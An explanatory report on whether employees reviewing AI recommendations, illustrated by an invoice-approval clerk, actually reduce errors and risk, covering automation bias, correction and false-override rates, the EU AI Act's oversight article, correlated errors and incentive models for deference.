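# People working with AI recommendations in business: whether they defer too much and what that does to risk

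## Two arguments about people working with AI recommendations

Many companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend decisions that an employee then makes or approves. A recruiter might get a ranked shortlist, a credit officer a risk score, and a procurement director an ordered list of suppliers. Companies usually call this arrangement a "human in the loop" and present it as a safety measure, because the employee can reject the recommendation when the AI is wrong. People who study or run such systems disagree about how often employees catch the AI's mistakes, and so about whether the pair makes fewer costly mistakes than either would alone. The question affects a growing share of firms. Tony Bader, co-founder of the firm Innovative Solutions, cites OECD figures in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) showing that 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025.

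One example is a clerk who approves or rejects suppliers' invoices. For each invoice, an AI system compares the amount with the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's earlier bills, then recommends approving or rejecting it. The clerk can open the same documents. Each invoice has a right answer because the company either owes the money or does not, but nobody may learn it until an auditor looks months later.

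The company can arrange the work in three ways. In the first, the AI advises and no money moves until the clerk decides. In another, the AI acts with the clerk's approval, for example by preparing a batch of fifty payments that the clerk releases or stops. Gurtu (2026), in *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie*, argues that real approval needs a defined checkpoint before any consequential action, a record good enough to reconstruct why the software acted as it did, and a practical way to interrupt an action under way. Gurtu, who runs the AI company Airrived, thinks most products sold as "human-in-the-loop" fall short of that.

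The company can also split the work, so that the software pays routine invoices without review and passes unusual ones to the clerk. Alex Moehring of Purdue University suggests in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that this may work better than keeping a person nominally in charge of everything, at least where the AI's confidence is high. The company can also split the work on a single invoice, with the software matching the figures and the clerk judging whether the supplier did the work. Evidence about one arrangement does not apply directly to another, because the clerk's role differs. A clerk who receives advice can form a view before looking at it, while a clerk who approves a batch starts with actions the software has already prepared. When invoices are split between software and clerk, nobody sees a forged one that the software has classified as routine.

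### Reliance, overrides and risk

An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation, as when the AI recommends rejecting an invoice and a clerk pays it anyway. The clerk may have paid a valid invoice or let a bad one through, so the number of overrides alone doesn't show whether the clerk is improving decisions.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation when one's own judgment would have been right. Suppose the software recommends paying for a delivery that never arrived. Without the software, the clerk would have noticed that there was no delivery note, but the clerk sees "approve" and pays. Under-reliance means overriding a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. For example, the software recommends rejecting a duplicate invoice, but the clerk, who has known the supplier for years, pays it a second time.

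*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers, uses a looser definition, under which accepting any wrong advice counts as over-reliance. This is easier to measure, but it includes mistakes the software did not cause, such as accepting a forgery that would have fooled the clerk anyway. The review also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A clerk who thinks poorly of the software may still click through its recommendations on the last day of the month because the queue is long.

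Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy, which some researchers call complementarity, means that the two together do better than either alone. Suppose the clerk alone gets 90 invoices in 100 right and the software alone gets 95. If the two together get 93, the company has augmentation without synergy, and it would make fewer mistakes using the software alone. If they get 97, it has both. When the software is more accurate than the clerk, synergy requires the clerk to correct more of the software's mistakes than they introduce.

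Mistakes do not all cost the same, so risk here means the chance of an error times its cost. Suppose paying a fake invoice costs the company $20,000, and rejecting a genuine one costs $100 in late fees and phone calls. Working alone, the clerk pays one fake invoice and rejects twenty genuine ones in every thousand, at a cost of $22,000. With the software, the clerk pays two fakes and rejects only five genuine invoices. Errors fall from 21 to 7, which a vendor could truthfully advertise as a two-thirds cut, but their total cost rises to $40,500.

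### The argument that a person makes the pair safer

Jesse McCrosky, an architect of generative AI systems at Egen, says in TechTarget's *Humans and AI* that keeping a human in the loop "is risk mitigation". This is close to the default view in business. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes combining people and AI as the supposed gold standard for modern organizations, with AI supplying scale and speed while people supply judgment and accountability.

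The clerk and the software have different information. The clerk knows that the purchasing manager agreed to a higher price over the phone, which no database records. The software can compare a bill with four thousand earlier ones and find a bank account number that has changed by two digits. If they make mistakes on different invoices, each has a chance to catch the other's. According to Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), the idea of human–AI collaboration assumes that people and AI together should outperform either alone because their skills complement each other. The Stanford professor Erik Brynjolfsson similarly argued in Axios' *The smartest AI is dumb without people* (2022) for AI that helps people do their jobs over AI that imitates them. His case rests largely on productivity and pay, however, and a tool can raise both without preventing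 any errors.

People can also handle cases nobody planned for. Suppose a supplier merges with another and sends its first bill under a new name and tax number. The bill fails every automatic check even though the company owes the money, but a clerk can sort it out with one call. McCrosky gives the example of radiologists, who investigate scans that don't make sense as well as reading the ones that do. If this argument is right, a person will be most valuable where past data are a poor guide.

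A person can also answer for the result. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, quotes a 1979 IBM training manual: "A computer can never be held accountable". The manual concluded that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Accountability gives the unpaid supplier someone to complain to, which is useful even if the clerk catches no errors. It may also make the clerk more careful, and only that effect would lower the chance of an error.

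### The argument that approval is a formality

Bader accepts that a person should sign, but doubts that the signature has much effect. By the time the clerk looks at the screen, the software has ranked the invoices, summarized the documents and set one answer as the default. Bader argues that the signature records who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. The clerk could still object, but the deadline is close and agreeing takes one click. Disagreeing means opening four documents and perhaps explaining the delay to a manager, so deferring becomes routine without anyone choosing it.

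Repetition also makes people more likely to defer. In *A Human in the Loop Is Not in Charge*, Safahi (2026) describes years of watching fraud and compliance queues in the payments business. Reviewers read the first case of the morning properly, glanced at the fortieth, and were clicking by reflex by the hundredth. Safahi does not blame them. They had learned from experience that the system was almost always right or harmlessly wrong. Their managers measured throughput, every hold brought a complaint, and nobody thanked them for a correct stop.

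On this view, people get worse at reviewing an AI's recommendations as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that firms will find it harder and more expensive to motivate careful checking as AI errors become rarer. For example, if one recommendation in a thousand is wrong and a proper check takes three minutes, the clerk spends fifty hours checking for each error found, and nearly all of those checks find nothing wrong. Bader adds that people who accept machine outputs for years may lose the expertise they would need to recognize an exception. The company then runs smoothly until the market changes or the model encounters something new, which is when, according to the opposing argument, the clerk is needed.

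This argument is strong, but alone it proves less than its proponents suggest. A clerk who approves everything wastes a salary but adds no risk compared with running the software alone, because the error rate is still the software's own. If the software is more accurate than the clerk, approving everything even produces fewer errors than the clerk would make unaided. The extra risk comes from the company's belief that someone is checking, which may lead it to buy a weaker system, let it handle larger payments or drop the quarterly audit. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a critic, Walter, on that belief: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

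Bader and Safahi also write from experience, and neither reports how many wrong recommendations went through or how many a fresh reader would have caught. Those numbers would settle most of the dispute, because both sides want a capable person involved and differ mainly over what that person still notices after seeing the AI's recommendation.

### Where the term "automation bias" comes from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised this worry before modern AI, about process plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators watched for faults. Companies installed the computers because they did the job better than the operators, then asked the operators to check the computers' work, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Experiments on vigilance had already shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about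 half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log did not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge still thought operators were needed, because designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. More may therefore depend on the operator as the system becomes more advanced.

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation, where Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues were using it by the mid-1990s for errors that pilots made with computer aids. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) has the term in its subtitle. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the case deserves. The group divided the errors into two types. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission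 error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. The clerk makes an omission error by overlooking a duplicate that the software did not flag, and a commission error by following its recommendation to reject a valid bill while the matching purchase order is open on the screen.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an early test of whether an aid makes people less watchful. Eighty students flew simulated flights that included 100 events needing a response, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. On average, those with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with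 0.18 for those without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%.

Even so, the group with the aid scored higher overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Subtracting the published scores shows that the aid gained its users about eleven correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost them about six on the other twelve. If a mistake on those twelve did twice as much harm as a mistake elsewhere, the group with the aid carried the greater risk despite its higher score. The participants were students earning course credit while doing several tasks at once, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what would happen in an accounts office.

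*Automation Bias*, a cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that professional pilots also relied too much on automation. The researchers tried to make some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked more and made fewer errors. This is a problem for the IBM argument as a way to reduce error, because a company can assign responsibility far more easily than it can make someone feel it. But the finding is a correlation that the researchers looked for afterwards, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

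A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. The term has since spread to office work along with the software. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias published between 2015 and 2025, in fields including healthcare, law and public administration. Crosman reported in *Another potential AI problem* (2026) that by June 2026 bank leaders were starting to fear that bored staff would miss the mistakes of models that are right most of the time.

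### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European lawmakers have relied on the first argument and addressed the danger raised by the second in the same article. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them, to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on that output, which the article calls "automation bias". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) likewise describe this as a requirement to enable awareness. Awareness may not be enough, since Skitka's students knew their aid could fail and followed it anyway. As of December 2026 the duty does not yet apply. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it starts on 2 December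 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and national preparations. Annex III includes employment and credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. It does not list invoice checking, so the article will cover many tools that recruiters and credit officers use, but probably not the clerk's.

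## How the team's error rate depends on the accuracy of each side

Whether having a clerk review an AI's invoice recommendations reduces errors depends on three rates. The AI's accuracy, a, is the share of its recommendations that are right. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong recommendations that the clerk turns into right decisions. The false-override rate, d, is the share of right recommendations that the clerk turns into wrong decisions.

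Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 800 are right, so a is 0.80. The clerk spoils a share d of the 800, which leaves 800 × (1 − d) right decisions. The clerk also rescues a share c of the 200 wrong ones, which adds 200 × c. Dividing the total by 1,000 gives the accuracy of the team, T:

T = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

For a clerk who accepts everything, c and d are both zero and T equals a. Review beats the software alone only if the errors the clerk removes, (1 − a)c, outnumber the errors the clerk adds, ad. Rearranging gives the threshold:

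c/d > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right recommendations for every wrong one. It is 4 when the software is 80% accurate, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. This threshold rises steeply because more accurate software leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. A clerk who catches half the mistakes of 99%-accurate software still raises the team's error rate if they spoil more than about one in 200 of its right recommendations. This fits the pooled experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), where adding a person tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was more accurate than the person.

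The formula also covers a clerk who ignores the software. If the clerk is right 85% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the software's, c is 0.85 and d is 0.15 on a pay-or-reject decision. The ratio is about 5.7, high enough for the clerk to make fewer errors than software that is 80% accurate, but not software that is 95% accurate. When the clerk's and the software's mistakes are unrelated, ignoring the software leads to fewer errors than always following it exactly when the clerk is more accurate.

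### A thousand invoices

The clerk makes 150 errors in 1,000 invoices when working alone. Two pieces of software could assist the clerk, one 92% accurate and the other 78%.

| Arrangement | Errors with 92% software | Errors with 78% software |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 150 | 150 |
| Clerk accepts everything | 80 | 220 |
| Review with c = 0.30, d = 0.02 | 74 | 170 |
| Review with c = 0.30, d = 0.05 | 102 | 193 |

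A clerk who corrects 30% of the better software's 80 mistakes removes 24 errors. If the clerk also wrongly changes 2% of its 920 right recommendations, that adds back about 18, so review prevents about six errors overall. If the clerk wrongly changes 5% instead, that adds 46 errors, more than the 24 removed, and the company would do better without the review. Even then, the team makes far fewer errors than the clerk would alone.

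With the worse software, the clerk's review cuts errors from 220 to 170, but the clerk would have made only 150 without any software. To match that with d at 0.02, the clerk would have to correct about 39% of the wrong recommendations.

So following the AI lowers the expected number of errors when the AI is the more accurate side and raises it when it isn't.

### What real reviewers' rates look like

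The values of c and d above are invented, but Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured real ones in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The participants had some experience with used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each saw advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that this advice was right exactly 75% of the time, so the threshold for c/d is 3.

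Accepting every AI answer would have given participants 75% accuracy. To match that, they had to correct the AI's mistakes at three times the rate at which they wrongly overrode its right answers. None of the four groups, which saw different displays, came close on average. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict corrected about 44% of its mistakes but wrongly overrode about 32% of its right answers, a ratio of 1.4, and got 61.8% of the cars right. Across the whole experiment, an override was more than twice as likely to add an error as to fix one. Participants received the same payment whatever they answered, so people with money at stake might do better.

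A second result from the same experiment shows how overall accuracy can mislead as a measure of a review system. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 66.9%, but c fell to about 35% and d to about 23%. They did better because they agreed more often with the AI, which was usually right, and not because they had become noticeably better at telling good advice from bad.

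*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) offers a way to separate these effects by treating checking as signal detection, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. It converts c and d into positions on a normal curve, and the distance between them, in standard deviations, measures the checker's sensitivity. The used-car participants score about 0.3 with the plain display and 0.4 with the fullest one. The invented clerk with c = 0.30 and d = 0.02 scores about 1.5.

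If a manager tells this clerk to be more suspicious without supplying new information, sensitivity stays at 1.5, so c and d rise together. When the clerk corrects half the wrong recommendations, the clerk also spoils about 6% of the right ones. With the 92% software, errors rise from 74 to 98. The manager might still be pleased, because the clerk would catch many more wrong recommendations. A test that counts only these catches rewards suspicion, so the paper recommends scoring false alarms as well.

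*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar separation. It compares the real person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but judges perfectly, in each case, how likely each side is to be right. The difference in their performance is the loss from poor discrimination. Any remaining gap between the ideal decision-maker's performance and the best attainable performance comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. A firm can shrink that remaining gap by telling staff to follow the AI more or less, but reducing the loss from poor discrimination requires better information or better reviewers.

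A reviewer's c, the share of the system's errors they catch, also varies from one system to the next. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces, most of which commercial face-recognition software had wrongly matched. Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches at a looser security setting and 21% at a strict one, so c fell from about 0.92 to 0.79. A stricter setting removes the easy mistakes and leaves pairs of strangers who look alike. It can still be much safer overall, since it can cut false matches a hundredfold while the reviewers' miss rate goes up two and a half times.

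The same reviewers accepted only 67% of the true matches, which makes d about 0.33. It is probably lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the hardest true matches, counted "I am not sure" as a rejection, and made three quarters of the pairs false. They also hid the software's verdicts, so the study measures how well people judge the photographs without the software's influence. The most useful finding for a buyer may be that reviewers' miss rates differed nearly twofold between four algorithms of comparable accuracy. The same clerk's c can therefore differ considerably between two products with the same a.

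### Errors that cost different amounts

In accounts payable, some errors are more costly than others, though so far we have counted them all the same. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems built by language models, includes a task of screening supplier invoices. It bases 30% of the score on the share of bad invoices that the system flags, because missing a bad invoice is the costly error.

Unequal costs change the threshold. Removing an error now saves whatever that error would have cost, and adding one costs whatever the new error costs, so the requirement becomes:

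c/d > [a/(1 − a)] × (cost of an added error ÷ cost of a removed error)

If 999 in every 1,000 recommendations to pay are right and both kinds of error count equally, the clerk would need a ratio of 999 to justify overriding them. With the earlier figures of $20,000 for paying a fake invoice and $100 for rejecting a genuine one, the required ratio falls to about 5, because a good override saves 200 times what a bad one costs.

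For recommendations to reject, the costs are reversed. If nine in ten of these recommendations are right, the threshold would be 9 if both kinds of error cost the same. But a good override saves only $100, while a bad one pays a fake invoice, so the threshold rises to 1,800. A clerk with these costs should be quick to question a payment the software has approved and very slow to release one it has blocked. A general instruction to override more or less often will be wrong for one of the two kinds of recommendation.

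Checking has a cost too. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, works out when it is worth paying. Accepting a recommendation costs the chance that it is wrong times the loss from an error. Reviewing it costs the reviewer's time plus the chance that the decision is still wrong afterwards, times the same loss. If L is the loss from an error and k is the cost of a review, putting c and d into Lonkar's rule shows that review pays when:

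[(1 − a)c − ad] × L > k

The bracket is the gain in accuracy per invoice. For the clerk with c = 0.30 and d = 0.02 and the 92% software, it is 0.0056. If three minutes of the clerk's time cost $1.50, review pays for itself only when the average error costs more than about $270. In a business where most errors cost $100, this clerk's reviews lose money even though they improve accuracy.

*Queue & AI* (2026) also accounts for the delay that reviewing one draft causes for everything behind it in the queue, which review budgets rarely include. Because of this delay, a busy office needs a higher risk of error before checking is worthwhile. Partial checks may help there. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for planted mistakes in financial briefs by looking up figures in company statements. It caught 32% of them with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The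 first lookup caught a disproportionate share because the reviewer picked the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but a clerk who knows to check the bank account number first could benefit in the same way.

### An AI that is better on average and worse where it matters

A single accuracy figure also mixes easy cases with hard ones. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 invoices are routine and 50 are unusual, such as first bills from new suppliers or bills with changed bank details. The software is 94% accurate on routine invoices and 54% accurate on unusual ones, so its overall accuracy is still 92%. The clerk is slightly below 85% accurate on routine invoices, because the work is boring, and 90% accurate on unusual ones. An error costs $100 on a routine invoice and $5,000 on an unusual one.

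| Who decides | Routine errors | Unusual errors | All errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 57 | 23 | 80 | $120,700 |
| Clerk | 145 | 5 | 150 | $39,500 |
| Software on routine, clerk on unusual | 57 | 5 | 62 | $30,700 |

The software makes about half as many errors as the clerk, but its errors cost the company three times as much in total. A manager who compared only average error rates would give the software all the work. Lonkar proves that with any weighted average of several qualities, a system can score higher overall and still be worse on the most important one. Lonkar proposes setting a separate limit for each critical kind of error and considering a system's average only if it stays within every limit.

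Splitting the work gives the best result in the table, but it requires a way to identify unusual invoices and a clerk who is better than the model at handling them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) states that sending a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that group, whatever their average accuracies over all cases.

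*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice system that sends a document to a person when the figures fail a consistency check or the software's confidence is low. On 100 real business documents, the automated version got 92.5% right and the version with human review got 98.5% right. If the whole improvement came from the reviewers, they corrected at least 80% of the mistakes. They took about 45 seconds per flagged document, compared with 120 seconds to process one entirely by hand. Some of the improvement may have come from the software, though, because the system also used people's corrections to improve its own instructions. Gosmar and Zenezini were testing their own system, and the task was to copy figures from a page where the reviewer could see the right answer, which is easier than deciding whether the company owes the money.

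Knowing that the AI has low confidence is less useful when the person reviewing its answer doesn't know the answer either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was right on only 46 of the 122 questions where its confidence was low. At that accuracy the threshold for c/d is about 0.6, so even a mediocre reviewer ought to help. Yet people who saw the model's top two answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. With more than two possible answers, an override can replace one mistake with another, and c counts only overrides that end in the right decision.

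### Accuracy that changes over time

The two columns in the first table could also describe the same model at different times. A model that was 92% accurate in spring might be 78% accurate in autumn because the company has taken on suppliers whose invoices look different. A clerk who has learned to follow the model would then make 220 errors per thousand instead of 80, and nothing on the screen would show that its accuracy had dropped.

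Even so, averaged over a year, blind acceptance produces fewer errors than the clerk working alone unless the bad conditions last for half the time. The company would do much better if it noticed the change and switched away from blind acceptance, but vendors' test results may not help it notice. Lonkar warns that tests which split pages at random can put the same supplier's template in both the training data and the test data, so they overstate the software's accuracy on templates it has never seen. A buyer should ask for a separate accuracy figure for unfamiliar templates.

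### Errors that arrive together

Suppose a company handles 1,000 invoices a day and gets 8% of them wrong. If the errors are independent, the daily count has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 9. The company would almost never see a day with more than 120 errors, so it can staff the complaints desk with that limit in mind.

If the software is instead perfect on 92% of days and has a fault on the other 8% that makes every decision wrong, the average is still 80 wrong decisions a day, but the standard deviation is about 271. On roughly twenty working days a year, all thousand decisions would be wrong. An annual accuracy report would show 92% for both systems.

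Real software falls between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two invoices, p is the error rate and n the number of invoices, then the variance of the daily count is:

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With ρ at zero this gives the standard deviation of 9, and with ρ at one it gives 271. Even a correlation of 0.01, far too weak to notice by looking at pairs of invoices, raises the standard deviation to about 28.

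Processing more invoices doesn't remove this effect. If errors are independent, the error rate on 10,000 invoices has a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points, which keeps shrinking as the number of invoices grows. With ρ at 0.01, the standard deviation can never fall below 2.7 points. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a similar result for many AI agents built on one shared model. A fault in that model is a common shock, and adding agents doesn't remove the resulting loss. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and their numbers are illustrative. Nobody has yet worked out how large the effect is in practice.

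Adding a second model from another vendor may protect against the first model's mistakes less than a buyer expects. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

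In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether a single shared algorithm is so dangerous. They object to the quick comparison with farms that plant one crop and lose all of it to one disease, and they doubt that using the same algorithm everywhere makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere. Their subject is fairness in areas like hiring and lending, but a similar doubt applies to invoices. If every error costs $100 and has no further effect, 80 errors a day and 1,000 errors on 8% of days cost the same over a year. Bunched errors are worse when losses compound, for example when a thousand wrong payments empty the account or a dozen unpaid suppliers stop deliveries in the same week.

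A reviewer can also catch more mistakes when they are bunched. A clerk who sees forty absurd recommendations in a row will probably stop the run and call someone, which brings c close to one for the rest of that day. If the clerk instead kept correcting only 30% of the mistakes on a day when all 1,000 recommendations were wrong, 700 would get through. Stopping a bad run may be the best reason to keep a person near the process, and an average value of c doesn't capture it.

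Whether people notice that an AI has become less accurate depends on how obvious the fault is. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and early September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints looked much like normal variation in feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late in the month. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one of the bugs affected a small percentage of requests to one model for about a month. A clerk reading one answer at a time would have had little chance of recognizing such a fault, but someone comparing this week's error rate with last month's might have noticed it.

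### How a firm can measure c and d

Most firms already have the override rate, but a manager who sees only that rate can't tell whether overrides are reducing errors or adding them. Suppose clerks override 42 of every 1,000 recommendations from the 92% accurate software. If every override fixes a mistake, the team makes 38 errors. If every override replaces a right answer with a wrong one, it makes 122.

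The range can be wider still. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed how researchers measure reliance, likewise conclude that neither how often people agree with an AI nor how often they switch to its answer shows whether they were right to agree or switch.

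For decisions with two possible answers, the firm needs only two more figures. The override rate, o, equals ad + (1 − a)c, and the gain from review, T − a, equals (1 − a)c − ad. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives:

c = (o + T − a) / [2(1 − a)]

d = (o − T + a) / (2a)

In the used-car experiment, o was 30.5% and T averaged 63.9% across all the displays, so c was about 0.39 and d about 0.28. But a firm can measure a and T only if it has ground truth, a correct answer to check each decision against. Without ground truth, it can't know whether its reviewers help.

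Finding out which answers were right usually means paying for an audit. The auditor has to check accepted recommendations as well as overridden ones, because the accepted ones include the mistakes the clerk missed. Ideally, the auditor can't see what the AI recommended, since they might defer to it as the clerk did. In Mishra and colleagues' study, three car experts set the right answers without seeing the AI's advice.

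The firm must also decide in advance what counts as wrong. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI products that write up medical consultations, found that the share of notes with a flagged error ranged from 28% to 97% depending only on the review standard. Swings that large in an invoice audit would hide any effect of the clerk. The firm might count an invoice as wrong only if it paid the wrong amount or the wrong party, and use that definition in every audit.

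c is hard to measure when the software is accurate, because only wrong recommendations count towards it. If the software is 99% accurate, an audit of 1,000 invoices will include about ten wrong recommendations. If the clerk caught three of them, the estimate of c is 0.30, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.65. A firm also needs a large sample to show that errors are rare. Lonkar calculates that it needs about 2,995 independent cases without a single error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in a thousand. In practice the firm would need more, because errors on invoices from the same supplier tend to occur together, so the cases are not independent.

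A firm can get more mistakes to study by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones. The planted mistakes need to look like the software's own mistakes, or the clerk's score will reflect how obvious they are. They also need to be rare, because a clerk who sees a wrong recommendation every ten minutes will be more alert than one who sees one a month.

Measuring over-reliance also requires knowing what the clerk would have decided without the AI. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers asked people for a first answer before showing them the advice. A company could do the same with a sample of invoices, although committing to an answer first may change how the clerk treats the advice.

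*Beyond AI advice* (2026) also describes a method that doesn't change the clerk's routine. It compares people who see the AI's advice with a separate group who don't. Suppose 40% of clerks working without the software disagree with a recommendation, but only 10% of those working with it do. The advice has changed the answers of 30 out of every 40 clerks who would have disagreed, an acceptance rate of 75%. Averaging this rate separately for right and wrong recommendations shows whether people switch to the AI's answer more often when it is right. The method needs several clerks to judge the same invoice, so a company would probably run it once, on a few hundred old invoices with known outcomes.

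## Formal models of why people defer and why combining judgments can fail

The correction rate and the false-override rate describe what a reviewer does, but not why a capable clerk would accept a recommendation they could have improved on. In one model, the clerk accepts it because checking takes effort. In another, combined decisions go wrong because people count the same evidence twice. A theorem about combining predictions applies even to people with neither problem.

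### Deferring to save effort

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled a person who sees an AI's recommendation and either accepts it or ignores it and solves the case alone. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, used a slightly more general version to explain over-reliance. A right decision brings a reward γ and a wrong one a penalty β. Solving the case takes effort, which lowers the payoff by λ, while accepting takes none. The person is right with probability P_H when solving the case, and the AI with probability P_AI. The person knows both probabilities and picks the option with the higher expected payoff.

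Accepting is worth P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β. Solving is worth P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ. Setting the first at least as high as the second and rearranging gives the condition for accepting:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose P_H is 0.85, λ is 0.2, and γ and β are both 1. The last term is then 0.1, so the person defers to any AI that is more than 75% accurate. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accepting its recommendation is worth 0.6 and solving the problem themselves is worth 0.5, so the person accepts even though they know they are more accurate than the AI.

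Nobody in this model is lazy, biased or misinformed. Higher stakes shrink the gap, but it closes only when effort is no burden. With γ and β at 10, the person would defer only to an AI above 84%.

The model also implies that a better AI can make the pair less accurate. With an AI that is 74% accurate, the person solves every case and gets 85% right. If the AI improves to 76%, the person starts accepting every recommendation, and the pair's accuracy falls to 76%. A trial that gave recruiters better or worse AI looked for a similar effect among professionals.

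For the same reason, Bansal and colleagues argued that developers should train an AI for the cases in which people will follow it, even if that makes it less accurate overall. On an artificial dataset, their method raised the team's expected payoff from 0.52 to over 0.60 with a much less accurate model. But the payoff actually earned fell on all four real datasets, so the evidence supports their argument better than it supports their training method.

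### The bonus that removes the gap

Holstein and colleagues propose paying a bonus θ to a person who solves a case independently and gets it right. Solving is now worth an extra P_H × θ on average, and the condition for accepting becomes:

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The gap disappears when the bonus θ equals λ/P_H, which in the example is 0.2/0.85, or about 0.235. The bonus has to be larger than the effort because the person collects it only 85% of the time.

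If the bonus is too large, the person rejects advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are. At θ = 0.4, they would accept only an AI that is at least 92% accurate, so they would reject one that is 90% accurate. To set the right bonus, a firm needs to know how much effort each case takes and how accurate each person would be. It must also be able to tell whether the clerk solved a case or copied the AI's answer. Holstein and colleagues tested two versions of the bonus in an experiment, with mixed results.

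### When deferring is good for the firm

Holstein and colleagues call deference in this gap over-reliance. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to those of the 80% accurate AI, then in 17 of 100 cases the AI is wrong and the person would have been right. Accepting the AI's answer in those cases is over-reliance by the usual definition. In another 12, the AI is right and the person would have been wrong. Solving all 100 cases instead of deferring would therefore produce five more right decisions. Each replaces a penalty of 1 with a reward of 1, so the total gain is 10, but the effort would subtract 20.

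If the firm bears that effort, for example because it pays for the clerk's time, it is better off when the clerk accepts. Bansal and colleagues counted effort as a loss to the whole team, so in their version the same threshold is the best policy. The definitions that Raees and Papangelis collected leave effort out, so some sensible saving of effort counts as a failure under them. Holstein and colleagues concede that workers may legitimately prefer to save effort when stakes are low.

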